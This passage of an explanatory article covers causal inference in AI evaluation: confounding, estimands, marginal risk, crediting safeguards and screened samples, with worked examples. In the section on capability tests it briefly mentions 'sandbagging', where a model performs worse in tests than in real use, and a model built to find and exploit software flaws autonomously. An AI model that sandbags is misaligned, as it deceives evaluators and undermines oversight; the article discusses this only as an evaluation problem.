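# Using non-causal evaluation results to justify AI deployment decisions

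## What makes an evaluation finding causal?

An AI evaluation is a structured attempt to learn what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or what happens when people use it. Developers run evaluations before they release a model. Government institutes run them to judge risks, and hospitals, schools and companies read the results when they choose a product. Some evaluators ask a model a fixed set of questions and count the right answers. Others hire testers to provoke harmful output, and still others review records of ordinary use. A few run randomized trials in which some participants work with the system and the rest work without it.

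Most readers of evaluation results are deciding whether to release, buy, restrict or regulate a system. A *causal finding* is about what would change if someone acted, for example if a hospital deployed a system instead of withholding it. A *non-causal finding* is a description, a correlation or a prediction, and by itself it leaves open what any action would change. Opinions differ on how far non-causal findings can justify a decision. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes the strict position that deployment decisions, safety thresholds and public policy all require causal evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more accommodating. Its 2026 call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that automated tests cannot meet every objective but recommends them as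 potentially useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. Judging between these positions requires knowing what makes a finding causal.

### Description, prediction and causal inference

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides work with data into three tasks. Description summarizes some feature of the world in numbers, such as the share of patients in a health database who have diabetes. Prediction maps some features of the world to others, such as measurements at admission to an intensive care patient's probability of dying within a week. Causal inference estimates what the world would have been like if something had been different. The paper's example compares the death rate in a population if everyone had been screened for colorectal cancer with the rate if nobody had.

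All three can arise from the same subject. A researcher with the health records of older women might sort stroke patients into groups (description), estimate a woman's chance of a stroke next year (prediction), or ask whether starting a statin would lower that chance on average (causal inference). Similarly, a company that has bought an AI coding assistant can count how often its code passes the company's tests, predict which requests it will handle badly, or ask whether giving it to engineers reduces the number of faults that reach customers.

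Prediction and causal estimation differ in how researchers can check the answer. A forecaster can hold back some data, predict it and measure the error. A researcher who estimates a causal effect from ordinary records can't test it this way, because the records contain only what happened, not what would have happened under a different action. Hernán and colleagues illustrate this with smoking in pregnancy and infant deaths. Women who smoke while pregnant differ from those who don't in drinking, diet and access to prenatal care, which also affect infant mortality. These differences cause *confounding*, the distortion that arises when something influences both the action and the outcome (for AI systems, both which system people use and how things turn out). Adjusting for everything that correlates with smoking doesn't solve the problem. Birthweight correlates with smoking, but smoking itself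 lowers birthweight, and researchers who adjust for it get the absurd result that smoking appears to protect small babies. To decide what to adjust for, researchers have to know or assume which variables affect which.

Confounding is a problem only for causal inference, whereas a biased sample or a bad measurement can also spoil a description or a prediction. A forecaster can correctly find that hospital stays predict death among heart patients, but would be wrong to conclude that hospitals should stop admitting these patients.

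Random assignment removes most of the need for causal background knowledge, since a coin toss is unrelated to a person's diet or drinking. But a causal finding need not explain the effect. Hernán and colleagues point out that a trial can measure an effect whose mechanism nobody understands, which is why they object to calling causal inference "explanation".

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians make the idea precise with potential outcomes. Let A be an action and Y an outcome someone cares about. Y(a) is the outcome that would occur in a given case if A took the value a. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) applies this notation to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A might be the choice of model that answers a user's query, and Y whether the answer succeeded.

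For a yes-or-no action, write 1 for deploying a system and 0 for withholding it. The effect in a single case is Y(1) − Y(0). The average effect over a population is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E denotes an average. Nobody can observe both terms for the same patient at the same time. She starts the statin or she doesn't, and the other outcome stays hypothetical. Researchers therefore compare groups, and everything depends on whether the groups are alike.

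The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a second notation for the same distinction. E[Y | A = a] is the average outcome among the cases in which a actually happened. E[Y | do(A = a)] is the average outcome if someone intervened and set A to a in every case, which is the same quantity as E[Y(a)]. Anyone with the records can compute the first average, but the second describes a situation that may never have occurred. Under random assignment the two are equal, apart from chance. Without it, they can differ in size and even in which action has the better average outcome.

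### A worked case of confounding

Frauen and colleagues use the example of a router, software that sends each query to one of several models. Suppose a company runs a small model and a large one, and its router sends most hard queries to the large model. After 2,000 queries, the log looks like this.

| | Easy queries solved | Hard queries solved | All queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
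| Large model | 95 of 100 (95%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) |

The large model is 21.5 percentage points worse overall (last column), but it does better on both easy and hard queries. The overall figures are misleading because difficulty affected both the router's choice of model and the chance of success, so the large model's average comes mostly from hard queries.

To estimate what each model would do if it handled everything, take its success rate in each class and weight the classes by their share of all queries. The log holds 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard queries, so each class counts for half:

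- small model: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%
- large model: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

In the notation above, E[Y | A = large] is 63.5% and E[Y | do(A = large)] is 77.5%. For the small model, the figures are 85% and 65%. The large model appears to be 21.5 points worse but is actually 12.5 points better. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and Hernán and colleagues argue that it puzzles people because they don't see that the right analysis depends on the causal structure of the problem.

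The correction works only if, within each class, the router's choice was unrelated to anything else that affects success. If the router also sent vaguely worded queries to the large model, and vague queries are harder to answer, splitting the log by difficulty removes only some of the confounding.

### Estimand and identification

Even with the right correction, the question "how much better is the large model?" is ambiguous until we specify the *estimand*, the exact quantity that an evaluation aims to estimate, including its population, action and outcome. The log above can be used to estimate at least three, each relevant to a different decision. The large model's average advantage over all queries is 12.5 points, which is the relevant number for a company choosing one model to run everything. A company that wants to retire the large model would lose its advantage only on the queries that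 now go to it. Nine in ten of those are hard, so the loss is 18.5 points. A company that wants to retire the small model would gain 6.5 points on the queries that the small model now answers.

Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, use the term "target substitution" for replacing a hard question with one that is easier to compute. For example, an analyst asked whether a treatment reduces mortality might fit a predictive model and report the treatment's coefficient. A subtler version can occur in trials of AI systems, where the effect of *offering* people an assistant and the effect of *using* it are separate estimands because some participants with access never open the program. For a policy of general rollout, the effect of the offer is usually the relevant one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting both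 effects and fixing the estimand before collecting data, so that researchers cannot choose the more favorable one afterwards.

A purely descriptive score needs an estimand too. *New Report* (2026), NIST's summary of its work on statistical models for evaluation, separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions are themselves a sample. NIST notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a test in biology, chemistry and physics, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A reader who sees only "model A beat model B" can't tell which kind of accuracy the evaluator means.

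Once the estimand is chosen, the next question is whether it is *identified*, meaning that the available data and stated assumptions determine its value. Sosa and Betancourt define an estimand as identified if any two possible states of the world that would generate the same distribution of data also give the estimand the same value. If two such states give it different values, the data cannot show which value is correct.

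The router log shows how this happens. Without the column that records difficulty, it contains only 850 successes in 1,000 queries for the small model and 635 in 1,000 for the large one. Those results could arise in the case above, where the large model is better by 12.5 points. They could equally arise if the router assigned queries at random and the large model were worse by 21.5 points. Sosa and Betancourt prove that no estimation method can succeed in both cases, however much data it has from the same router. With enough data, a successful method would almost certainly give an answer close to +12.5 in the first case and close to −21.5 in the second. But the data follow the same distribution in both cases, so any method has the same probability of giving a particular answer in each, and it can't be almost certain to give two distant answers.

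Frauen and colleagues describe an equivalent problem in grading AI output. Suppose a developer uses a language model to grade answers, the grader favors long ones, and the developer has no human ratings to check it against. Grading more answers then makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias toward length.

Each way around this problem has a drawback. The analyst can collect new information (by restoring the difficulty column, or having the router choose a model at random for some queries), adopt a stronger assumption, change the question, or report the whole range of values that the data allow. Without the difficulty column or added assumptions, the analyst can conclude from the company's log only that the large model's average effect is between −60.75 and +39.25 points, a range so wide that it is of little use.

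### Internal and external validity

Researchers who run trials group the ways a causal claim can fail under internal and external validity. *Internal validity* is the degree to which a study shows that the claimed cause produced the result within the study. The raw comparison of the two models has very little of it. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, systems and settings. The corrected advantage of 12.5 points may be sound for the company that kept the log but too high for a buyer whose queries are 95% easy. Even if both models keep their success rates in each class, that buyer should expect an advantage of 5.75 points. The users, tasks and settings that a decision concerns are its *target population*, which here means the buyer's own users and queries.

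Random assignment protects internal validity, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several ways a trial of an AI system can still go wrong after proper randomization. Participants in the group without access may use a public chatbot on their own, which reduces the difference in AI use between the groups. The provider may also update the model halfway through, which changes what the group with access is using. External validity can suffer when participants come from online panels and know the technology unusually well, when tasks are short and artificial, or when the model version is no longer on sale by the time the results appear. Strength in one kind of validity doesn't make up for weakness in the other. A flawless trial on students leaves the effect on experienced nurses uncertain. In a large log from the relevant hospital wards, the choice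 of system may still be confounded with the difficulty of the case.

### What each kind of evaluation supports

The table sorts common kinds of evaluation by the strongest claim each supports without extra assumptions or a second source of data. "Correlational" here means that two things tend to occur together, so one can help predict the other.

| Evaluation | What happens | Claim it supports unaided |
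|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Evaluators score a model's output on a fixed set of items | Descriptive for one model; causal for a swap of models on those items |
| Red-team test | Testers try to provoke harmful or forbidden output | Descriptive: this failure can occur |
| Preference leaderboard | People choose between answers from two models | Correlational; causal for those people's choices if the platform assigns models at random |
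| Usage log | An operator records who used which system and what followed | Correlational |
| Survey | Researchers ask people about their use and their results | Descriptive or correlational |
| Incident count | Someone tallies reported harms | Descriptive |
| Uplift trial | Researchers randomize people to work with or without the system | Causal, for the people, tasks and system version in the trial |

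One successful red-team attack is enough to refute the claim that a system never produces instructions for a weapon, and no statistics are necessary. But red-team results don't show how often the system fails in ordinary use, because the testers were deliberately looking for failures. Incident counts do come from real use, but the total depends on how many people use the system and how many of them report harms. A system with twice as many reported incidents as its rival has half as many per user if it has four times as many users.

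Whether a preference leaderboard's findings are causal depends on how the platform assigns models to prompts, which readers rarely see. Frauen and colleagues treat the model as the action and the prompt as a potential confounder. Differences in the votes reflect the models if the platform assigns them to prompts at random, but if harder prompts tend to go to particular models, prompt difficulty confounds the ranking. Missing votes can also distort the ranking, for instance when people skip the longest or most difficult answers.

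The main problem with usage logs and surveys is that people choose whether to use AI. Early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated than their colleagues, and they might have outperformed them without AI.

An *uplift trial* is a randomized trial that compares people with and without access to an AI system. It is the only entry in the table whose design directly measures an effect on people. Despite the name, access can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse.

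By the standards of both papers, logs alone cannot establish a causal effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reserves causal claims for randomized designs. Hernán and colleagues would reject that as a general rule. Much of their paper argues against the old doctrine that only experiments justify causal conclusions, and they teach students to specify the experiment they would have liked to run and then imitate it with existing records. The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because the guidelines are written for experiments and set other designs aside, while Hernán and colleagues insist that causal estimates from records depend on expert assumptions that the data cannot verify.

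### Why a benchmark is a mixed case

The strict guidelines hold that benchmarks typically support "descriptive claims at most". That is right for a single score, since "This model answered 71% of the items correctly" describes what happened on those items. A comparison of two models can support a causal claim, because the evaluator decides which model gets which item and normally gives both models all of them. One model therefore can't get more of the hard items, as happened in the router log.

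An evaluator is better placed than most experimenters because the same test question can go to both model A and model B, whereas a patient cannot both take and not take a statin. The evaluator can therefore observe both potential outcomes, apart from the randomness in a model's answers, which repeated runs will average out. Hernán and colleagues similarly concede that the line between prediction and causal inference stops mattering for decisions in a game like Go, where the rules are known and an algorithm can play any number of games. So "replacing A with B raises the share of correct answers on these items by six points" is a causal finding, provided that the two models ran under the same conditions. If B had more attempts or better tools, the six points are the combined effect of the new model and those advantages.

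Still, this finding doesn't show which feature of B made the difference, because two models usually differ in size, training data and later fine-tuning at once. To attribute the difference to a particular source of training data, a developer would need models that differ only in that source, but Frauen and colleagues note that retraining a model for every candidate mixture of data is often infeasible. An engineer needs that explanation to reproduce the gain, although a buyer choosing between two finished products can decide without it.

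The swap also doesn't show what deployment will do to people. Benchmarks measure whether outputs are correct, but schools and hospitals care whether pupils learn or patients recover, which also depends on whether people ignore the output, misread it or rely on it too heavily. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and concludes that success on benchmarks is often a weak proxy for human outcomes. In education, for example, systems that helped students complete a task frequently failed to improve what they retained or could apply elsewhere. A collection of cases like this shows that the gap exists, but not how common it is. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) adds, citing earlier studies, that models with comparable capability scores can behave differently enough to produce different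 outcomes for their users.

A benchmark compares one model with another, but a hospital that has no AI system yet needs to compare how its staff perform with the system and without it. The benchmark tests neither condition. Some evaluators add a human baseline by giving the same items to people. This helps put the model's score in proportion, but it compares people alone with a model alone, while the hospital is proposing that its staff work with the model.

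## Which deployment decisions depend on a causal claim?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* supports its strict position by pointing out that AI use and performance can rise together in an organization without one causing the other. The most motivated employees may have adopted the tool, or management may have reorganized the department in the same month. A director who buys the tool for everyone and expects the same improvement is relying on a causal claim that the correlation doesn't support.

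The argument is sound for that purchase, but it covers only decisions that depend on how access to AI affects people. The guidelines give reviewers a template for a trial's findings: in a stated population, assignment to AI access caused a change of a stated size in a human outcome, compared with a stated alternative, over a stated period. They treat a claim that doesn't fit the template as a likely overreach, which is a good test for trials. But a regulator could reasonably act on the claim "this model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a bank's software", which has no comparison group and no human outcome.

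Deciding whether to deploy a system means comparing what happens with it and what happens without it, so every such decision is causal. But an evaluation doesn't have to supply the whole comparison, because the decision maker may already know part of it.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. A study of rain would help both, but the first needs to know whether dances cause rain, while the second needs only the chance of rain.

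Let Y be the outcome (rain), X₀ the action, and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the action's direct value at a given level of the outcome. An umbrella's value depends on whether it rains, so computing this term requires a forecast of Y. The product that follows is how much the outcome matters times how much the action changes it, and computing it requires a causal estimate. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so for them ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and the forecast is enough. Ignoring its cost, a rain dance has no value apart from the rain it brings, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and the decision depends entirely on the causal estimate.

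Deployment is usually a yes-or-no choice, and the same split works there. With 1 and 0 as before, the difference in payoff is

π(1, Y(1)) − π(0, Y(0)) = [π(1, Y(0)) − π(0, Y(0))] + [π(1, Y(1)) − π(1, Y(0))].

The left bracket holds the outcome Y at what it would have been without the action, and the right bracket contains the action's effect on Y. If the action does not change Y, the right bracket is zero.

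Suppose getting soaked is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella. The umbrella is then worth taking whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20%, and the forecaster doesn't need to understand why it rains. Kleinberg and colleagues write that such problems require only a small prediction error, and that the coefficients behind the prediction can be biased or have no causal meaning. But the calculation still depends on the causal fact that umbrellas keep people dry. That fact is part of the payoff function, which they assume the policymaker knows. A decision is therefore a pure prediction problem only when the effect of the action is already known.

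The paper's medical example depends heavily on such prior knowledge. Replacing a worn hip or knee improves the rest of a patient's life, but recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who soon dies. Kleinberg and colleagues studied 98,090 beneficiaries of Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, who had such an operation in 2010. They trained a model on two-thirds of them to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2% died in that period, compared with 43.5% of the 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, according to the paper's table. (The text gives 56%, but only 43.5% is consistent with the statement that this group accounts for a tenth of all futile operations.) They then simulated, for all of Medicare, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to eligible patients at median risk. In the simulation,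 this averted 10,512 futile operations and freed $158 million a year, but postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

Kleinberg and colleagues take the benefit of surgery from existing medical knowledge rather than estimating it. They also assume that surgery doesn't affect who dies. Complications kill some patients in the first weeks, so they left out deaths in the first month. Finally, they assume that the riskiest patients don't gain unusually much from the operation. They checked this indirectly and found that physical therapy, joint injections and doctor's visits for joint pain didn't vary significantly with predicted risk. If the riskiest patients did get far more relief per month, ranking patients by predicted mortality would deny surgery to some of the people who need it most.

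Several of the same researchers later studied judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues concluded that getting value from predictions requires, among other things, "unbiased decision counterfactuals", meaning sound estimates of what would have happened if the judges had decided differently. So even leading advocates of prediction don't think a good forecast can justify a policy by itself.

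Some decisions about AI require only a prediction. Suppose a software company predicts which requests its coding assistant will get wrong and sends those to engineers. Rerouting a request doesn't change how the assistant would have handled it, so a good forecast of failure is enough, provided the company knows its engineers can do the work. The decision to buy the assistant depends more on a causal claim, since most of the assistant's value lies in the changes it brings about.

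### Six decisions and their estimands

The table shows how this distinction applies to six common decisions. In security, a "threat model" describes who might attack, with what means and why.

| Decision | Estimand | What the evaluation has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two models for fixed work | Average difference in net value if each model did all of the buyer's tasks | A causal comparison of the models, which side-by-side tests can give |
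| Plan capacity or cost | Expected load or spending over the planning period | A forecast |
| Ask whether a system can do a dangerous task | Highest success rate that anyone in the threat model could get from it | A description |
| Claim a benefit | Average change in people's outcomes if they are offered the system instead of continuing as usual | A causal effect on people |
| Claim low marginal risk | Expected harm with the release minus expected harm without it | A causal effect on harm |
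| Credit a safeguard | Expected harm without the safeguard minus expected harm with it, everything else unchanged | A causal effect on harm |

Choosing between two models depends on a causal claim, but one that is relatively easy to test, because a buyer can run both models on the same sample of its own tasks. The outcome should account for price and delay as well as quality. Frauen and colleagues suggest measuring a model's utility as a preference score minus a penalty for delay. Suppose model A solves 82% of tasks at 4 cents per task and model B solves 78% at 1 cent per task. If a solved task is worth 50 cents, A yields 37 cents per task and B yields 38, so the buyer should choose B despite its lower score. A is the better choice if a solved task is worth more than 75 cents. The buyer learns the difference of four percentage points from the test and already knows the prices. Even a somewhat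 biased test can pick the right model if the gap is wide.

However, the tasks are not fixed if employees give a better model harder jobs. The tasks then depend on which model is chosen, and a test on last year's tasks no longer matches the estimand.

A company can plan server capacity from a forecast, without a causal claim, because buying servers doesn't change how many requests arrive, unless the service is so slow that users give up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that has already decided to add monitoring with a similar overhead, and would need 100 servers without it, should order 120. The company does need a causal claim if its plan includes something that changes demand, such as a price cut, because usage at the old price doesn't directly show what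 people will do at the new one.

### The asymmetry of capability tests

One genuine success is enough to show that a system can do a dangerous task. Evaluators must check that the task was realistic, that the grader made no mistake and that no tester supplied the crucial step, but they don't need a control group.

Failures are much harder to interpret than successes, because the system may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have found the way to elicit it. The estimand in the table is the highest success rate an attacker could achieve with any available method, including better prompts, extra tools, further training and more attempts. The success rate measured with one method is only a lower bound on this maximum, which may be far higher.

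An evaluator can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who makes 100 independent attempts will see only failures about 90% of the time, while an attacker who makes 5,000 has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. More attempts would reduce this problem, but no number of attempts with one prompt can rule out that another prompt would work better.

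OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling models that could cause severe harm, calls for evaluators to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available "scaffolds" (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). If the company plans to release a model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone could then modify, the tests should include further training. Even so, OpenAI regards any single round of such testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. The framework also allows evaluators to respond to "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a test than in real conditions, with a conservative upper estimate of its ability.

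A negative result can still support a decision to release. It is most convincing when the evaluators had more skill, time and access than any plausible attacker, or when the model fails at a much easier version of the task. But a weak search only establishes a lower bound on what the model can do, so it doesn't justify a developer's claim that "the model cannot do this."

OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in the company's framework. After more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that the model meets that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. This finding doesn't depend on comparing hackers who have Astra with hackers who don't, because the framework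 defines the Critical cyber level by what a model can do without human intervention.

This is a counterexample to the claim that all safety thresholds require causal evidence, although a defender of the claim can answer that the ability to cause harm isn't itself harm, and that someone must still connect the exploit to an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. OpenAI makes this connection in its threat model. It closely tracks only capabilities for which it can identify a plausible "causal pathway" to severe harm, and it argues for the pathway rather than measuring an effect. Astra's designation therefore combines a descriptive finding with a causal assumption. That is a defensible basis for requiring safeguards, but it wouldn't support an estimate of how many attacks the safeguards will prevent.

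### Claims of benefit

The strict position is strongest when a developer claims that a system helps people. Suppose a hospital group finds that wards using an AI note-taking tool finish their paperwork 40 minutes earlier. In the guidelines' template, the claim would be that, over some number of weeks, offering nurses the tool caused them to finish 40 minutes earlier than they would have with the old software. The hospital's records can't support that claim if, for instance, the wards that volunteered for the tool were mainly well-staffed ones.

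A descriptive count can still measure a system's effect when everyone knows what would happen without the system. A town archive may hold a million handwritten pages that nobody has the money or time to transcribe. If a model transcribes 900,000 of them accurately, the archive gains 900,000 usable pages, because without the model it would gain none. Such cases are probably less common than vendors suggest, since the real alternative is often cheaper software or a different use of the same budget. The count also doesn't show whether historians learn anything from the pages.

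### Marginal risk

A model that gives accurate information about dangerous viruses sounds alarming, but much of that information is also on the public internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that researchers who ignore this point can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Their subject is open models, whose weights anyone can download. They ask about *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. In the notation of potential outcomes, if H is harm, the marginal risk of a release is

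E[H(release)] − E[H(baseline)].

This is a causal estimand, and its value depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues mention existing technology such as web search, closed models that people can use only through the developer's service, and other baselines that may be hypothetical. The comparison with closed models matters because their safeguards can fail. An open model may add a lot to what people can do with a search engine but little to what they can do with a closed model whose safeguards they can bypass.

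Their framework asks an analyst to take six steps:

1. Name the threat, including the attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that the studies may be correct in what they cover but don't by themselves show an increase in marginal risk.

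Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let non-experts produce images of a specific person, people had already suffered harm, and good defenses were hard to find. Both judgments date from February 2024, and the one on security has become a poor guide to current systems. They had assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Astra's abilities show why an analyst would now have to repeat the assessment, even though Astra isn't an open model.

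A benchmark score doesn't measure most of what determines marginal risk. The following invented figures illustrate this for one month of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal money or passwords.

| | Messages sent | Share that passes the filters | Share of recipients deceived | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10,000 | 10% | 2% | 20 |
| With the model, same volume | 10,000 | 10% | 3% | 30 |
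| With the model, higher volume | 50,000 | 10% | 3% | 150 |
| With the model, higher volume and better filters | 50,000 | 2% | 3% | 30 |

Suppose criminals send 1,000 scam emails, and using a model to write them raises the share that succeed from 2% to 3%. If nothing else changes, the marginal risk is 10 victims. If the model also lets criminals write five times as many emails, the marginal risk is 130 victims, and if email providers respond with better filters, it falls back to 10. A persuasion benchmark would give the model the same score in all three cases. At best, it could measure the rise from 2% to 3%. Usually it omits even the 2%, because it scores the model's messages without a comparison group of human-written ones.

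A descriptive figure can sometimes set an upper limit on a causal effect. If investigators could count every fraud in which criminals used the model, that count would be the most frauds the release could have added, apart from indirect effects such as distracting the police. The limit is useful when the count is low and nearly complete, but counts of crimes are rarely that complete.

Developers have since written marginal risk into their own rules. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The company also tracks a risk closely only if it is "net new", meaning that people couldn't produce the same outcome at the same scale and cost with earlier tools.

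Fixing the baseline at 2021 shows how small increases add up across models. If each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of success by one percentage point, none looks important next to its predecessor, but the tenth is ten points above the start. But a comparison with 2021 measures what AI has added since then, rather than what would change if the company withheld this particular model. That change may be small if equally capable models are already on sale.

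The framework's safeguard requirements do depend on other companies' models. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. A known weakness of this reasoning is that if either of two models would be enough for an attack, each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing given the other's, even though the attack would have been impossible if neither had released a model. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits this race to the bottom, but developers can still use the same argument to justify weaker safeguards.

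A company can also set a counterfactual threshold without collecting counterfactual evidence. OpenAI's routine evaluations are automated tests that measure "proxies" for a threshold. If a model stays below the levels set for these tests, OpenAI's internal safety group may conclude that no further study is needed. More expensive work, such as laboratory studies with human participants, is optional. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, notes that it doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations, so outsiders can't tell from it how a test score translates into assistance to a novice. Constantin reports that OpenAI has been revising the framework since August 2026, and the new version may handle this differently.

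Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk wouldn't be enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework has no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, leaves out what society loses if a model stays closed, and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Crediting a safeguard

Developers often argue that a capable model is safe to deploy because of the protections around it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* names four: training the model to behave well, isolating it from other systems during research, blocking harmful requests, and monitoring. To credit any one of them with reducing harm, the developer has to know what would happen if that protection were missing and the others remained.

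A safeguard's own test score doesn't show how much the safeguard would add to a system. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a filter tested separately on the same requests blocks 800. The filter adds nothing if all 800 are among the 900 that the model refuses anyway, but it stops every request that would otherwise have succeeded if the 800 include the 100 that the model answers. Both cases are consistent with the two scores. The developer can find out which is true by running the requests through the model with and without the filter. This experiment takes little effort and gives a causal finding for that set of requests.

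The effect on harm is harder to establish. Some blocked attackers reword the request, some switch to another company's model, and some give up, and a fixed set of test requests can't measure how many do each. Restricting access to trusted customers also requires a forecast of which applicants would misuse the system. But a correct forecast shows only that the chosen customers are safe, and the rejected applicants may cause the same harm with a different tool.

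Monitoring brings back the overhead of about 20%. A company can budget for that without causal evidence about harm, but to judge whether monitoring is worth the money, it would need to know how many harmful acts would have gone ahead without it. The number of alerts is a poor substitute, because some people who triggered them would have failed anyway, and other people may have stayed away because they knew they would be monitored.

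## What does a screened sample do to a result?

Attackers who stay away because they fear detection never appear in a monitoring log. The log is a *screened sample*, a set of cases from which a rule or somebody's choice has removed some. Screening can remove participants, as when people who dislike a product ignore a survey about it. It can remove tasks, as when a company tests an assistant only on requests that have a clear right answer. It can also remove models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of AI models, had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Screening can also remove results, as when a developer runs ten tests and publishes the best six.

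Screening can improve an evaluation by removing benchmark questions whose official answers are wrong, since nobody needs to know how a model does on those. It becomes a problem when it removes cases that belong to the target population.

### The size of the error

Let Y be the outcome, and let S be 1 for a case that stays in the sample and 0 for one that doesn't. The error from reading the sample as if it were the whole population is

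E[Y | S=1] − E[Y].

The population average is a weighted average of the cases that stayed and the cases that didn't, so the error equals

P(S=0) × (E[Y | S=1] − E[Y | S=0]),

where P(S=0) is the share of cases removed. Suppose a hospital tests a transcription tool on recordings of consultations and discards the 20% with background noise. The tool transcribes 95% of the clear recordings correctly and would manage 60% of the noisy ones. The error is 0.2 × 35, or 7 percentage points, and the true success rate is 88%. Testing more clear recordings would not reduce this error.

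The error disappears if the removed cases would have had the same average result as the rest, for instance because they were removed at random. Errors in two scores can also cancel when the scores are compared. If noise lowers the scores of two rival tools by 35 points each, both look 7 points too good, but the difference between them is correct. For a causal effect, Y in the formula is the difference Y(1) − Y(0), and screening matters only if the effect differs between the kept and removed cases.

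### Selecting on a common consequence

Screening can also create a correlation between two unrelated qualities. Suppose vendors submit 400 products for a government contract. Half are secure, half are accurate, and the two qualities are independent, so there are 100 products in each of the four combinations. The agency shortlists every product that has at least one of the two qualities. On the shortlist, 100 of the 200 secure products are accurate, compared with all 100 of the insecure ones.

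Security and accuracy both affect whether a product is shortlisted, so looking only at shortlisted products creates an association between them. An insecure product had to be accurate to get onto the list, so an analyst who has only the shortlist might wrongly conclude that security measures harm accuracy.

In the router log, difficulty was a common cause, so comparing queries of equal difficulty helped. Holding a common consequence fixed, as we do when we look only at shortlisted products, produces the false correlation instead. The same thing can happen in a randomized trial if people abandon some tasks, because whether they finish may depend on both the tool they received and the difficulty of the task. Tool and difficulty can then be correlated among the finished tasks, even though they were independent when a coin toss decided who got which tool.

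### METR's two developer studies

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests AI systems, has run two trials of AI coding tools, and the later one shows both kinds of trouble. For the original trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor (a code editor with AI features) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

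The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. The tools are long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to be careful with self-reports.

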